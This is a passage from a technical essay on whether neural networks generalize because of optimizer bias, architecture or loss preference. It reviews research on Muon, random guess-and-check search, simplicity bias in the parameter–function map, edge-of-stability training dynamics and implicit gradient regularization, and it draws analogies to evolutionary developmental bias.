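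Muon is also a borderline case between loss preference and optimizer bias. Engineers often have the optimizer shrink every weight slightly at each step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, a method called decoupled weight decay. With gradient descent, the right amount of shrinkage takes the two-weight network to (0.98, 1.96) from any start, as the penalty did. But the loss is still only the squared error, which is about 0.01 at this point and zero on the line. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, showed that Muon with this kind of decay implicitly solves an optimization problem that limits the spectral norm of the weights. The result therefore comes from the optimizer, which in effect minimises a different objective from the one the engineer wrote down, rather than selecting among solutions with equal loss.

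### Different functions from the same training data

A different margin may not change a network's behavior in any way that matters in practice. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) looked for practical differences in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They started from the known result that, in two-layer linear networks, gradient descent from small weights learns the patterns in the data one at a time, beginning with the strongest. A simplified Muon learns all of them at the same speed.

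In one experiment, networks had to translate four numbers between seven input formats and seven output formats. The rule was the same for every pair of formats, but the training data covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. One network was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of the examples, and another with simplified Muon. Both learned the training pairs perfectly, but only the first also gave correct answers for the other pairs. The second had memorised each training pair separately. This is strong evidence of optimizer bias, because the two networks fit the training data equally well but computed clearly different functions.

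They found a similar difference in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When they tested it on steps of −2, which were not in its training data, the version trained with stochastic gradient descent did nearly as well as on steps of 2, but the version trained with the full Muon did badly.

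Muon sometimes does better than stochastic gradient descent. In another experiment, each training image contained a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position also gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, as the researchers wanted. When it was brighter, Muon did better, because stochastic gradient descent learned the pixel first. So the effect of an optimizer's bias depends on the data. This comparison is less controlled than the one in the translation task, because it used each network's best performance during training, when the losses may have differed. All these tasks are small and artificial, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they did not answer questions about Muon at larger scale.

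Pascanu and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent, a version of Adam, and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changes in different weights interact. They trained small networks on three tasks in succession. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal representations used fewer dimensions. The starting weights cannot explain these differences, because they were the same for each optimizer. But the team tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training based on performance on test data, so the networks may not have had equal training losses. The team describes its examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method.

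### What might correspond to development

In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) compare deep learning with biology by treating algorithms as an evolving population that researchers modify and pass on through their publications. They define development as everything that turns an algorithm's written description into a trained network, including training itself. In their comparison, the weights are the developing body, and the phenotype of a network that classifies inputs is the relation between its inputs and outputs.

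In this comparison, the optimizer is part of development, so a tendency to end at (1, 2) rather than (5/3, 5/3) would be a developmental bias. But training also uses the loss, so loss preference would be part of development too. The comparison therefore doesn't help separate optimizer bias from loss preference. Kaznatcheev and Kording wanted to explain why deep learning as a field improved so quickly, and their comparison is better suited to that than to explaining why one training run ended where it did.

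A different comparison seems to suit a single training run better, although it is an inference that the research on optimizers does not propose. The weights could correspond to the genotype, the function they compute to the phenotype, and a low loss to high fitness. The parameter–function map would then correspond to the genotype–phenotype map, and so to development. The optimizer would have to stand for both mutation and selection.

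The main mismatch between mutation and gradient descent is that mutation is not directed towards higher fitness, whereas gradient descent computes each step from the loss. In the Yampolsky–Stoltzfus model, the rate at which a variant arises can change without any change in its advantage. In gradient descent, production and selection are not separate, because at (0, 0) it takes a single step already directed towards lower loss, rather than generating steps in every direction and discarding those that raise the loss.

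Alberch's imagined breeding experiment without selection therefore has no equivalent in gradient descent. If an engineer made the loss equal everywhere, the gradient would be zero and the weights would never change. Choosing training examples at random doesn't solve this problem, because each step still comes from the loss on some of the examples, though *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) cites evidence that the resulting noise helps to determine which solution training reaches. Random starting weights are closer to mutation, since engineers usually draw them without using the loss.

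Even so, the loss doesn't determine the whole step. At (0, 0), many different small changes to the weights would lower the loss, because the network's output for the training example only has to rise. The optimizer determines how much each weight contributes. Many optimizers multiply the gradient by a set of numbers called a preconditioner, much as the breeder's equation for several traits multiplies the strength of selection by the heritable variation. If a preconditioner makes the steps in *w*₁ nine times as large and leaves those in *w*₂ unchanged, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends near (3.46, 0.77) instead of (1, 2). Unequal variation in beak shape can have a similar effect. But a breeder can measure variation among real animals before selecting any of them, while training offers no variants to measure because a preconditioner only rescales a step.

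For a single run, then, development corresponds better to the architecture's map than to the optimizer. Changing variables to *u* resembles a developmental bias, since it alters how a given change in the stored numbers affects the function. Scaling each step by |*w*| is more like a mutational bias, since it alters the changes themselves. The two kinds of bias can lead to the same result in networks, as they can in embryos.

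The architecture can also impose an absolute limit, which is the other half of the 1985 definition. If it forces the two weights to be equal, (5/3, 5/3) is the only zero-loss solution, whichever optimizer is used. In the original network, the optimizer's bias doesn't rule out any zero-loss solution, because training that starts at one stays there.

In larger networks, the optimizer might impose its own limits. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can compute from those training can reach. Their example is the recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and can in principle carry out any computation. They suggest that training may never find some of these computations because the gradient nearly vanishes in the regions leading to them. Random mutation does not need a gradient, so it could in principle cross these regions, however slowly.

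## Experiments that find solutions without gradient descent

Gradient descent needs a loss, but researchers can find networks that fit the training data without using gradient descent. In a procedure known as guess and check, they draw all of a network's weights at random, keep the network only if it gets every training example right, and repeat until they have a collection of such networks. They then use gradient descent to train networks with the same architecture on the same examples, and compare how the two groups respond to new examples. If the groups differ, the optimizer must have contributed something. If they behave alike, the architecture and the requirement to fit the training data are enough to explain the result.

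The network with two weights that has to output 5 for inputs 1 and 2 shows how a comparison with random search depends on the range from which the weights are drawn. If a researcher draws each weight uniformly from between −5 and 5 and keeps the pairs whose output is very close to 5, these pairs spread evenly along the line of zero-loss solutions. Their outputs for the new inputs 2 and 1 range from −5 to 10 and average 2.5, whereas gradient descent from (0, 0) gives 4. If the researcher instead draws the weights from between −3 and 3, the outputs range from 1 to 7 and average 4, the same as gradient descent. The apparent bias of gradient descent therefore depends on the sampling range, since the network and the optimizer are the same in both cases.

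Drawing weights at random, without requiring them to fit any data, comes close to the breeding experiment that Alberch could only imagine, because it shows which functions an architecture produces without selection. It also avoids the problem of unnoticed deaths, since every setting of the weights computes a function that a researcher can record. But Alberch wanted to know what the descendants of one cluster could become, whereas random draws have no ancestors and describe the whole map from weights to functions. They also leave out the optimizer, so they show what the architecture tends to produce but not how training affects this.

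### Random weights and Boolean functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network small enough for them to count its functions. (Camargo and Louis also worked on the biomorph study.) The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 units, and a single output of 0 or 1. Its units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function can be written as a list of 128 outputs, one for each combination. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them.

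The team drew up to 10¹⁰ settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, though none would have been likely to appear even twice if all were equally common. The *r*th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the most common one made up just over 1 per cent of the draws. The team estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but that estimate extrapolates the pattern far beyond what 10¹⁰ draws could show directly.

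The common functions were all simple. The team measured complexity roughly by how much the list of 128 outputs can be compressed, so a function that always gives 0 is about as simple as possible. As with mutations in the tooth model, an upper limit on a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists deep neural networks, along with RNA and protein structures, among the systems that show this simplicity bias.

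Valle Pérez and colleagues then trained the same network on some of the 128 inputs, using Adam and another variant of stochastic gradient descent because the plain version never reached zero errors. Training produced a given function with about the same probability as they estimated for random weights that fit the training examples. They called this promising evidence and said the question needed much more work.

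They also calculated an upper limit on the average error of random networks that fit a given training set. The more likely random weights are to fit the set, the lower the limit. They trained an image-recognition network to sort handwritten digits into two classes, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. It got 2.3 per cent of new images wrong, and the limit was 13.4 per cent. For CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the error was 32.0 per cent and the limit was 48.5 per cent. The limit applies to trained networks only if training selects among the weights that fit the set in much the same way as random sampling would.

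Calculating back from the 13.4 per cent gives a chance of roughly one in 10⁶²⁰ that random weights fit all 10,000 MNIST labels. Tossing a coin for each label would get them all right about once in 10³⁰¹⁰ attempts. Random networks are therefore far more likely than coin tosses to match the real labels, but nobody could find one that fits by drawing weights at random. The team estimated the probability with a Gaussian process, a formula for how the outputs of random networks would vary if their layers were infinitely wide.

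### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*) used the same approximation to compare random and trained networks on larger tasks. In their main experiment, they trained networks with two layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They then had each network label 100 new images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways, and counted two networks as computing the same function if all their labels matched.

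They trained a network from a million random starts with stochastic gradient descent and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which made up 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for the random draws. They found similar agreement with Adam and other optimizers, and on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data. They concluded that the bias of the parameter–function map is the main reason networks do well on new examples, and that the choice of optimizer is secondary.

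The number 10³⁰ makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Both methods label about 98 of the 100 images correctly, and there are only 5,051 ways to get at most two of them wrong. Mingard and colleagues also found that some images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Two methods that tend to get the same few images wrong will therefore often produce the same set of labels. An ambiguous digit may be hard for almost any method. The results for random networks also come from a calculation about infinitely wide networks, because nobody could collect a million random networks that fit 10,000 images.

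### Search without gradients

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, sampled actual network weights. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions which work well on new examples occupy much more of the space of weights than solutions which work badly. If so, any method that finds a solution is likely to find a good one. They also showed that bad solutions exist by deliberately training small networks to fit 11 examples while failing on five others.

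*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains how the volumes could differ so much. If each of *N* weights can move twice as far from one solution as from another before the loss rises noticeably, the first solution is flatter and occupies 2^*N* times the volume. For a network with 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

Chiang and colleagues used guess and check to train LeNets, which are small image-recognition networks, of different widths on 16 images of two MNIST digits. They also tried methods such as Pattern Search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. Other tests used all ten digits with 100 to 1,000 training images, or a larger network with five images per class. They report that, with so few examples, these methods produced networks about as accurate on new images as those trained by stochastic gradient descent.

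Pattern Search resembles biological evolution more closely than gradient descent does, because it proposes each change before using the loss to judge it. But it moves through the weights in small steps from a starting point, so it may have an optimizer bias of its own. Its success shows that networks can do well without gradients, but doesn't show that they can do so without any optimizer bias. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues accept that the tests with more examples do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

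*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares 11 gradient methods and two others on one image-recognition network. Whichever method trained it, the network did far better on new images than a linear model. The paper infers that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimizer. This is reasonable, but the 13 methods might also share a bias.

### Gradient descent with a better start

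Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that Chiang and colleagues had put gradient descent at a disadvantage by starting it from unusually large weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of these ReLU networks by 10 makes the outputs 10 times as large but does not change which class has the higher output.

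It makes a large difference to gradient descent. If a network's output favours the correct class by 0.2, the logistic loss is about 0.6, and training continues to reduce it. If the output favours the correct class by 20, the loss is about two in a billion and the gradient is similarly small. A network with large starting weights therefore almost stops learning as soon as it classifies every training image correctly.

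Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, gradient descent scored 83.6 per cent on new images, while guess and check scored 82.8 per cent. With the standard scaling of the starting weights, gradient descent scored 96.3 per cent, but the score for guess and check stayed about the same. The near-equality that Chiang's team found was mostly a result of the starting weights they chose.

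Both sides can still find support in these numbers. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, and random networks that fit just 16 images already score about 33 percentage points higher. Someone asking why networks do better than chance will therefore stress the architecture. Gradient descent adds fewer than 14 more points, but this removes nearly four-fifths of the remaining errors, so someone who wants a network that rarely makes mistakes will stress the optimizer.

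Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. They used LeNet and two other architectures on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10, with training sets of 2 to 32 images. For each training-set size, they collected 100 networks by each method and repeated this with four different selections of images. Wider networks did better after gradient descent, but random networks did about equally well at every width. Width also didn't change how likely random weights were to fit the training images. Peleg and Hein therefore attributed the benefit of width to the optimizer.

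Adding layers, by contrast, made random networks do worse, while trained networks either did worse too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attributed this to the architecture. They limited the claim to small training sets, since deeper networks often do very well with plenty of data.

Width is a feature of the architecture, so their result is about a combination of architecture and optimizer. Widening a network helps if gradient descent trains it, but does little for random search, so the benefit can't be divided into a share due to width and a share due to gradient descent. The optimizer may also play a part in the result for depth, because a similar decline in both groups need not have a single cause. On the easiest pair of digits, gradient descent made up for the extra layers in LeNet.

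### Equal errors but unequal losses

Guess and check makes networks equal in their number of training errors but not in their loss. Gradient descent keeps reducing the loss after it has eliminated every training error. Its advantage over random search could therefore come from a preference for lower loss rather than from optimizer bias in the strict sense. To separate the two, researchers have to compare networks with the same loss.

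The raw loss is unsuitable for this because it also falls when only the scale of the weights grows. Both teams therefore divided each network's outputs by a measure of its scale before calculating the loss. Chiang's team used the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Peleg and Hein used the steepest rate of change of output with input that they found among the training and test images.

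These measures can lead to different conclusions about width. A layer that passes 10 inputs through unchanged has a Frobenius norm of about 3.2, and one that does this with 100 inputs has a norm of 10. The Frobenius measure therefore makes the wider network's outputs look about three times smaller. When Peleg and Hein compared random networks at equal normalised loss, wider networks looked better by the measure Chiang's team had used and worse by Peleg and Hein's own, so they based their main conclusions on test accuracy, which doesn't depend on either measure.

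Peleg and Hein's best evidence for optimizer bias comes from networks trained on each image only once. These networks had about the same range of normalised losses as random networks, but they were more accurate on new images than random networks with the same loss. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random networks that already fitted the data, and it improved almost all of them. This result is less informative about optimizer bias because training also reduced the networks' loss.

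### Changing the distribution of weights

Drawing weights at random requires choosing a distribution, and that choice sets a baseline of the kind that biologists dispute. Random weights correspond to the baseline on which all genotypes are equally common, and random functions to the one on which all forms are. If a network has to fit 64 of the 128 inputs in the Boolean task, 2⁶⁴ functions are possible. A function drawn evenly from these would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Compared with that baseline, random weights have a very strong bias towards simple functions. A trained network that matches random weights therefore has the same strong bias relative to random functions, but no bias relative to random weights.

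Even "equally likely weights" is ambiguous. When the two-weight network's multipliers are *u*|*u*|, drawing *u* uniformly produces many more multipliers near zero than drawing the multipliers uniformly. But a researcher can specify the distribution of weights exactly and repeat the experiment with a different one. Biologists can raise mutation rates with chemicals, but they can't choose how likely each mutation is.

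Valle Pérez and colleagues had tried several distributions of weights and found little difference in the simplicity bias. With ReLU units, this was a weak test because the scale of the weights has little influence on how the network classifies its inputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) saw the lack of variation as a weakness of the earlier work, because researchers who couldn't change the simplicity bias couldn't rule out that some other property of the network was responsible for its good performance.

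They therefore switched to tanh units, whose output levels off at 1 or −1 for large inputs. The networks had 10 layers of 40 units and computed the same kind of seven-input functions. They drew 10⁸ parameter settings from bell-shaped distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8, and the simplicity bias weakened as the distribution widened. They also trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks that started from the widest distribution did much worse on the test. The starting distribution hardly mattered for very complex targets, because all the networks did badly on them.

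Even in the widest distribution, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Simple functions were still unlikely overall, because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, random weights are about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. The networks with a standard deviation of 1 came close to this. But if the probability of each function falls by only 30 per cent per bit, functions that are 20 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times as likely.

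In this experiment, the same distribution supplied the random draws and the starting weights for training, so widening it may also have changed how the optimizer behaved. Peleg and Hein's results show how much this can matter, since larger starting weights made their trained networks worse without affecting random search. But in the tanh networks, Mingard and colleagues could predict the main trends in training from the random draws and the target function, so the parameter–function map probably caused much of the decline.

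### Conflicting results from 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians have since proved results about random search, or "guess and check", in settings where experiments are impossible. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, in which the network is a product of matrices. It proves that guess and check gets worse as the matrices become wider, and that gradient descent is then better. It also proves that guess and check improves as the network gets deeper, that is, as the number of matrices grows, whereas Peleg and Hein found that it gets worse with depth.

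Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, asked whether optimizers have to be "secret geniuses" for networks to do well on new examples. They considered ReLU networks drawn evenly from all those that fit the training data, and proved that such networks do well if a much smaller network could also explain the data. The core of the argument is a comparison of volumes:

1. Suppose a network with *w* units in each layer explains the data, and the network to be trained has *W* units in each of *D* layers.
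2. The small network fits inside the large one if the weights leading from the spare units into its own units are close to zero. This fixes about *w* × *W* weights per layer, or *wWD* altogether. The other weights can take any value, because the spare units no longer affect the output.
3. If each fixed weight has to lie within a fraction 1/*q* of its range, about *q*^(−*wWD*) of all settings contain the small network and so compute the right function.
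4. A function that is wrong on a fraction *ε* of inputs fits *n* random training examples with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*εn*).
5. Among the networks that fit, those with an error above *ε* therefore become rare once *εn* is much larger than *wWD* × ln *q*.

With *w* at 5, *W* at 100 and *D* at 10, the argument fixes about 5,000 of the more than 90,000 weights. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the width, while the number of weights grows with its square. In the full proof, the small network's depth adds a further factor, because small errors in the weights can build up from layer to layer. The result also extends to data with some wrong labels.

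The theorem shows that optimizer bias isn't necessary for good performance when the data have a simple explanation and there are enough examples. But it gives only an upper limit on the error, and Madhow and Wang point out that nobody could carry out this kind of random search in practice. Gradient descent might still find much better solutions, or do well for a different reason.

The findings about network size compare as follows:

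| Work | Evidence | Random search in wider networks | Random search in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | LeNet with 16 images | Better at equal loss, by their own measure | — |
| Peleg and Hein | Three architectures with 2 to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* | Proof for matrix factorization | Worse | Better |
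| Madhow and Wang | Proof of an upper limit on error | Limit rises | Limit rises |

Differences between the tasks may explain some of these conflicts. A product of many random matrices usually has one pattern much stronger than the rest, so adding matrices should help random search if the target also consists of a few strong patterns. In Peleg and Hein's image tasks, deeper random networks were less likely to fit the labels. Depth would then help or harm depending on whether the functions it favours suit the task. Madhow and Wang's theorem does not contradict either result, since the actual error can fall while the theorem's upper limit on it rises.

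Small training sets are probably a more serious problem. A function that is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs has about a 3 per cent chance of fitting 16 random examples, but only about one chance in 10⁹⁷ of fitting 1,000. With 16 images, guess and check therefore accepts many mediocre networks that a larger training set would exclude. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* likewise suggests that flat, high-volume solutions may do badly when data are scarce. Random search might catch up with gradient descent on larger training sets, but it takes too long to run on them.

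Researchers have tried exploring the weights that fit the training data gradually, instead of waiting for a random draw that fits. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the recent experiments as seemingly contradictory. Random sampling led to poor results on new examples, whereas methods from molecular dynamics, which physicists use to simulate many interacting particles, gave the opposite result. These methods can handle larger problems, but because they move through the weights step by step, a researcher has to check that they have explored the space evenly and have not stayed near where they began before treating their results as random draws.

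## Low-loss solutions that training cannot stay at

Gradient descent can reach a zero-loss solution and be unable to stay there. It moves each weight by the slope of the loss multiplied by the step size. Where the loss curves sharply, the slope is large even close to the minimum, so a step can carry the weights past the minimum to a higher loss on the other side.

Close to a minimum, the loss is roughly ½*cx*², where *x* is the error (the distance from the minimum) and *c* is the curvature. The slope is then *cx*, so a step of size *s* turns the error *x* into

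(1 − *sc*) × *x*

The error shrinks only if 1 − *sc* lies between −1 and 1, so *c* must be below 2/*s*. Researchers call a minimum that meets this condition dynamically stable.

With a step size of 0.05, the curvature threshold is 40. Suppose two minima both have zero loss. At one, the curvature is 10, so each step multiplies the error by 0.5, and an error of 0.001 falls to about a millionth in ten steps. At the other, the curvature is 50, so each step multiplies the error by −1.5. The weights jump from side to side, and the same error grows to about 0.058 in ten steps. Weights that landed exactly on this minimum would stay, because the slope there is zero, but even a tiny disturbance would drive them away.

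When there are many weights, the curvature depends on the direction, and the largest curvature determines whether the minimum is stable. In the earlier network with two weights, the largest curvature is 10 everywhere on the line of zero-loss solutions, so training can stay at any of them with a step size below 0.2. Minima can differ in curvature when weights multiply one another. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and is trained to output 3 for the input 1 with the loss ½(*ab* − 3)². Every pair with *ab* = 3 has zero loss, and the largest curvature at each pair is *a*² + *b*². It is 10 when the weights are 1 and 3, and 50 when they are about 0.425 and 7.06.

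Both pairs multiply the input by 3, so here instability rules out some weights but no function. It can also rule out a function. If the network had to output 30 for the input 1, even the flattest solution, which has two equal weights, would have a curvature of 60, so training with a step size of 0.05 could not stay at any solution.

### Evidence from 2018

In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) asked which zero-loss solutions a given optimizer can select. They trained one network on 1,000 FashionMNIST pictures of clothing and another on 1,000 CIFAR10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Each gradient descent step used all the examples, and training continued until the loss was below 0.0001. They then measured the largest curvature of the loss at each solution and averaged it over five random starts.

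| Step size | Threshold | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Stability requires only that the curvature stay below the threshold, yet most of the solutions had curvature almost exactly at it. Flatter solutions existed, since training with larger steps had reached them. Wu, Ma and E suggested that sharp minima might be more numerous than flat ones, but they had not counted either kind.

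For stochastic gradient descent to stay at a minimum, the curvature must also not vary too much between examples. In one of their illustrations, the loss is the average over two examples, and two minima both have an average curvature of 2. At the first minimum, each example has a curvature of 2. At the second, one has 0.2 and the other 3.8. With a step size of 0.7, ordinary gradient descent multiplies the error by −0.4 at either minimum, so both are stable. Stochastic gradient descent that uses one random example for each step multiplies the error at the second minimum by either 0.86 or −1.66. One step on each example makes the error about 43 per cent larger, and in their simulations stochastic gradient descent always moved from the second minimum to the first.

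Wu, Ma and E called this variation between examples non-uniformity. With small batches, the non-uniformity of a stable minimum can be at most roughly the square root of the batch size, divided by the step size. They tested this limit by starting new runs from a solution with a non-uniformity of 51.7, which gradient descent had found with a step size of 0.1. The training set included 200 randomly labelled pictures. A run with four examples per step, for which the limit was 20, left the solution within a few steps, while a run with 100 examples per step, for which the limit was 100, stayed. Ordinary gradient descent also left when they raised its step size to 0.3 or 0.5. These are strong tests because the researchers chose the starting solution and could predict from its curvature what each run would do. Accuracy on new pictures rose only modestly, from 71.4 per cent to between 72.4 and 72.7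 per cent.

*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) showed that reducing the batch size can only lower the stability threshold. Even with moderate batches, the threshold is very close to that of ordinary gradient descent.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the curvature throughout training. It nearly always rose while it was below 2/*s*. When it reached 2/*s*, the weights began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction and the loss sometimes jumped. The curvature then hovered at or just above 2/*s*, but the loss kept falling over longer periods. The team called this regime the edge of stability.

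This explains why the solutions in the 2018 experiments lay so close to the threshold, without assuming that sharp minima are more common. During training, the curvature rises to the threshold and stops there. When the team cut the step size from 0.01 to about 0.0067 partway through a run, the curvature rose again from 200 and levelled off near the new threshold of 300. In one image-recognition network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. It rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, which may be why the clothing network's curvature stopped at 53.5.

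The threshold depends on the optimizer as well as the step size. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one. The usual form, Polyak momentum, is stable up to a curvature of 76 when the momentum setting is 0.9 and the step size is 0.05, so training could stay at the minimum with curvature 50. With the same settings, Nesterov momentum is stable only up to about 27. In the team's experiments, the curvature rose to each method's threshold and levelled off there.

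For classifiers trained with a logistic type of loss, the threshold may eventually exclude few solutions, since the curvature usually drops late in training as the network's outputs favour the correct classes more strongly. Wu, Ma and E used squared error because their analysis does not apply when the curvature vanishes at the minimum.

### How oscillation lowers the curvature

The network with weights *a* and *b* shows why a run at the edge does not break down. Suppose training starts at *a* = 0.43 and *b* = 7.06, next to the minimum with curvature 50, and uses a step size of 0.05. At first *a* oscillates, and each swing is about 1.5 times as large as the last. After 15 steps the output is about −5.5 instead of 3. The swings then shrink, and by step 22 the weights have nearly settled at *a* = 0.59 and *b* = 5.06, where the loss is zero and the curvature is about 26.

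The swings in *a* reduce *b*. When *a* is too high, the output is too high and *b* falls in proportion to *a*. When *a* is too low but still positive, *b* rises, but by less because *a* is smaller. If *a* is negative, *b* falls. So if *a* swings a distance *x* to either side, *b* falls by about *sx*²*b* per step on average, which lowers the curvature.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) uses the general form of this effect. A swing of size *x* in the steepest direction has the same average effect as an extra step of size ½*sx*² that lowers the largest curvature. Averaging out the swings gives a smooth path, called the central flow. While the largest curvature is below the threshold, this path runs downhill on the loss. At the threshold, it leaves out the part of the downhill movement that would raise the curvature further.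 This also determines the average size of the swings, because they must lower the curvature as much as the downhill movement would raise it.

They tested these predictions on six kinds of network, three trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three on sorting short lists of numbers. The weights generally stayed close to the central flow over thousands of steps but drifted far from the path that runs downhill without the correction. The flow also predicted the average loss and the size of the swings. In one network with a step size of 0.01, the curvature reached 200 around step 2,900, and the curvature in a second direction reached 200 around step 3,600. The flow matched the run through both changes.

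This is good evidence that oscillation limits the curvature, since the team predicted the size of the swings before comparing it with the run. But they derived the flow informally and did not explain the observed rise in curvature. The predictions were worse for large steps, for logistic-type losses and for networks with ReLU units, whose output has a sharp bend at zero. They also covered only small networks trained on every example at each step.

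### Measurements from 2026

In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that the curvature can stay well above the predicted threshold. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimizers at five step sizes each, and divided the measured curvature by each optimizer's predicted threshold. For gradient descent, the typical ratio rose from 0.90 at the smallest step size to 1.62 at the largest. The ratio stayed slightly below 1 for Adam and Polyak momentum but reached 21 for AdaGrad.

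Lee and Lee's explanation is that an optimizer's steps may hardly point in the direction of largest curvature, so that curvature has little effect on them. They propose measuring the curvature along the step the optimizer actually takes. Their ratio compares the loss that curvature adds during a step with the loss that the slope alone would remove, and its median never rises much above 1. This is largely to be expected, because the ratio is below 1 exactly when a step lowers the loss. If the loss falls on more than half the steps, the median must be below 1.

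These results come from one small network, but they show that the largest curvature can exceed 2/*s* during training. The limit is firmer at the end of training, because the weights cannot settle at an ordinary minimum whose largest curvature is above 2/*s* unless they land on it exactly.

Theorists are still working out why the threshold matters. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives 2/*s* from a single function of two consecutive positions of the weights. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves that gradient descent can converge at the edge under weaker assumptions than those of earlier proofs for very simple models.

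### Rewriting the step size as part of the loss

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, described the effect of the step size in a different way. They showed that gradient descent approximately follows a continuous downhill path on a modified loss:

*L* + (*s*/4) × *g*²

Here *L* is the original loss and *g* is the length of its gradient, which measures the steepness of the loss. The extra term comes from comparing a single step with a continuous slide:

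1. Suppose the weights slide downhill continuously for a time *s*. Near a minimum, the slide multiplies the error by *e*^(−*sc*), which is about 1 − *sc* + ½*s*²*c*².
2. One step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − *sc*. It goes further than the slide because it keeps using the slope from its starting point, while the slope under the sliding weights becomes gentler.
3. To make the slide match the step, add (*s*/4) × *c*²*x*² to the loss, where *c*²*x*² is the squared slope. Its own slope is ½*sc*²*x*, which over a time *s* moves the weights the missing distance, ½*s*²*c*²*x*.

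This effect of the optimizer can thus be described as a preference for solutions with a low modified loss. In the network with weights *a* and *b*, the modified loss is the original loss times 1 + ½*s*(*a*² + *b*²), where *s* is the step size. With a step size of 0.05, this factor is 1.25 where *a*² + *b*² is 10 and 2.25 where it is 50. While the loss is above zero, training therefore tends to move towards flatter solutions, where *a*² + *b*² is smaller. Barrett and Dherin confirmed in a network of this kind that larger steps led to solutions with smaller *a*² + *b*².

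But the gradient is zero at every minimum, so the extra term is zero there too, and the minima with curvatures 10 and 50 both have a modified loss of zero. The modified loss can influence which minimum a run approaches, but it doesn't rank them, so it doesn't turn the optimizer's bias into a difference in loss between finished solutions. Barrett and Dherin point out that the original minima remain minima of the modified loss and that the extra term does not help a run escape from them.

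The approximation also fails when the steps are too large for the curvature. With a step size of 0.05, the error is multiplied by the following amounts in each step:

| Curvature | Gradient descent | Slide on the original loss | Slide on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 30 | −0.50 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 50 | −1.50 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At curvatures of 2 and 10, the modified loss gives the better prediction. At 30, gradient descent jumps across the minimum, which continuous descent in one dimension cannot do. At 50, the modified loss predicts that the weights settle at the minimum almost at once, but they move away from it. The modified loss therefore leaves out the instability that prevents training from staying at this minimum.

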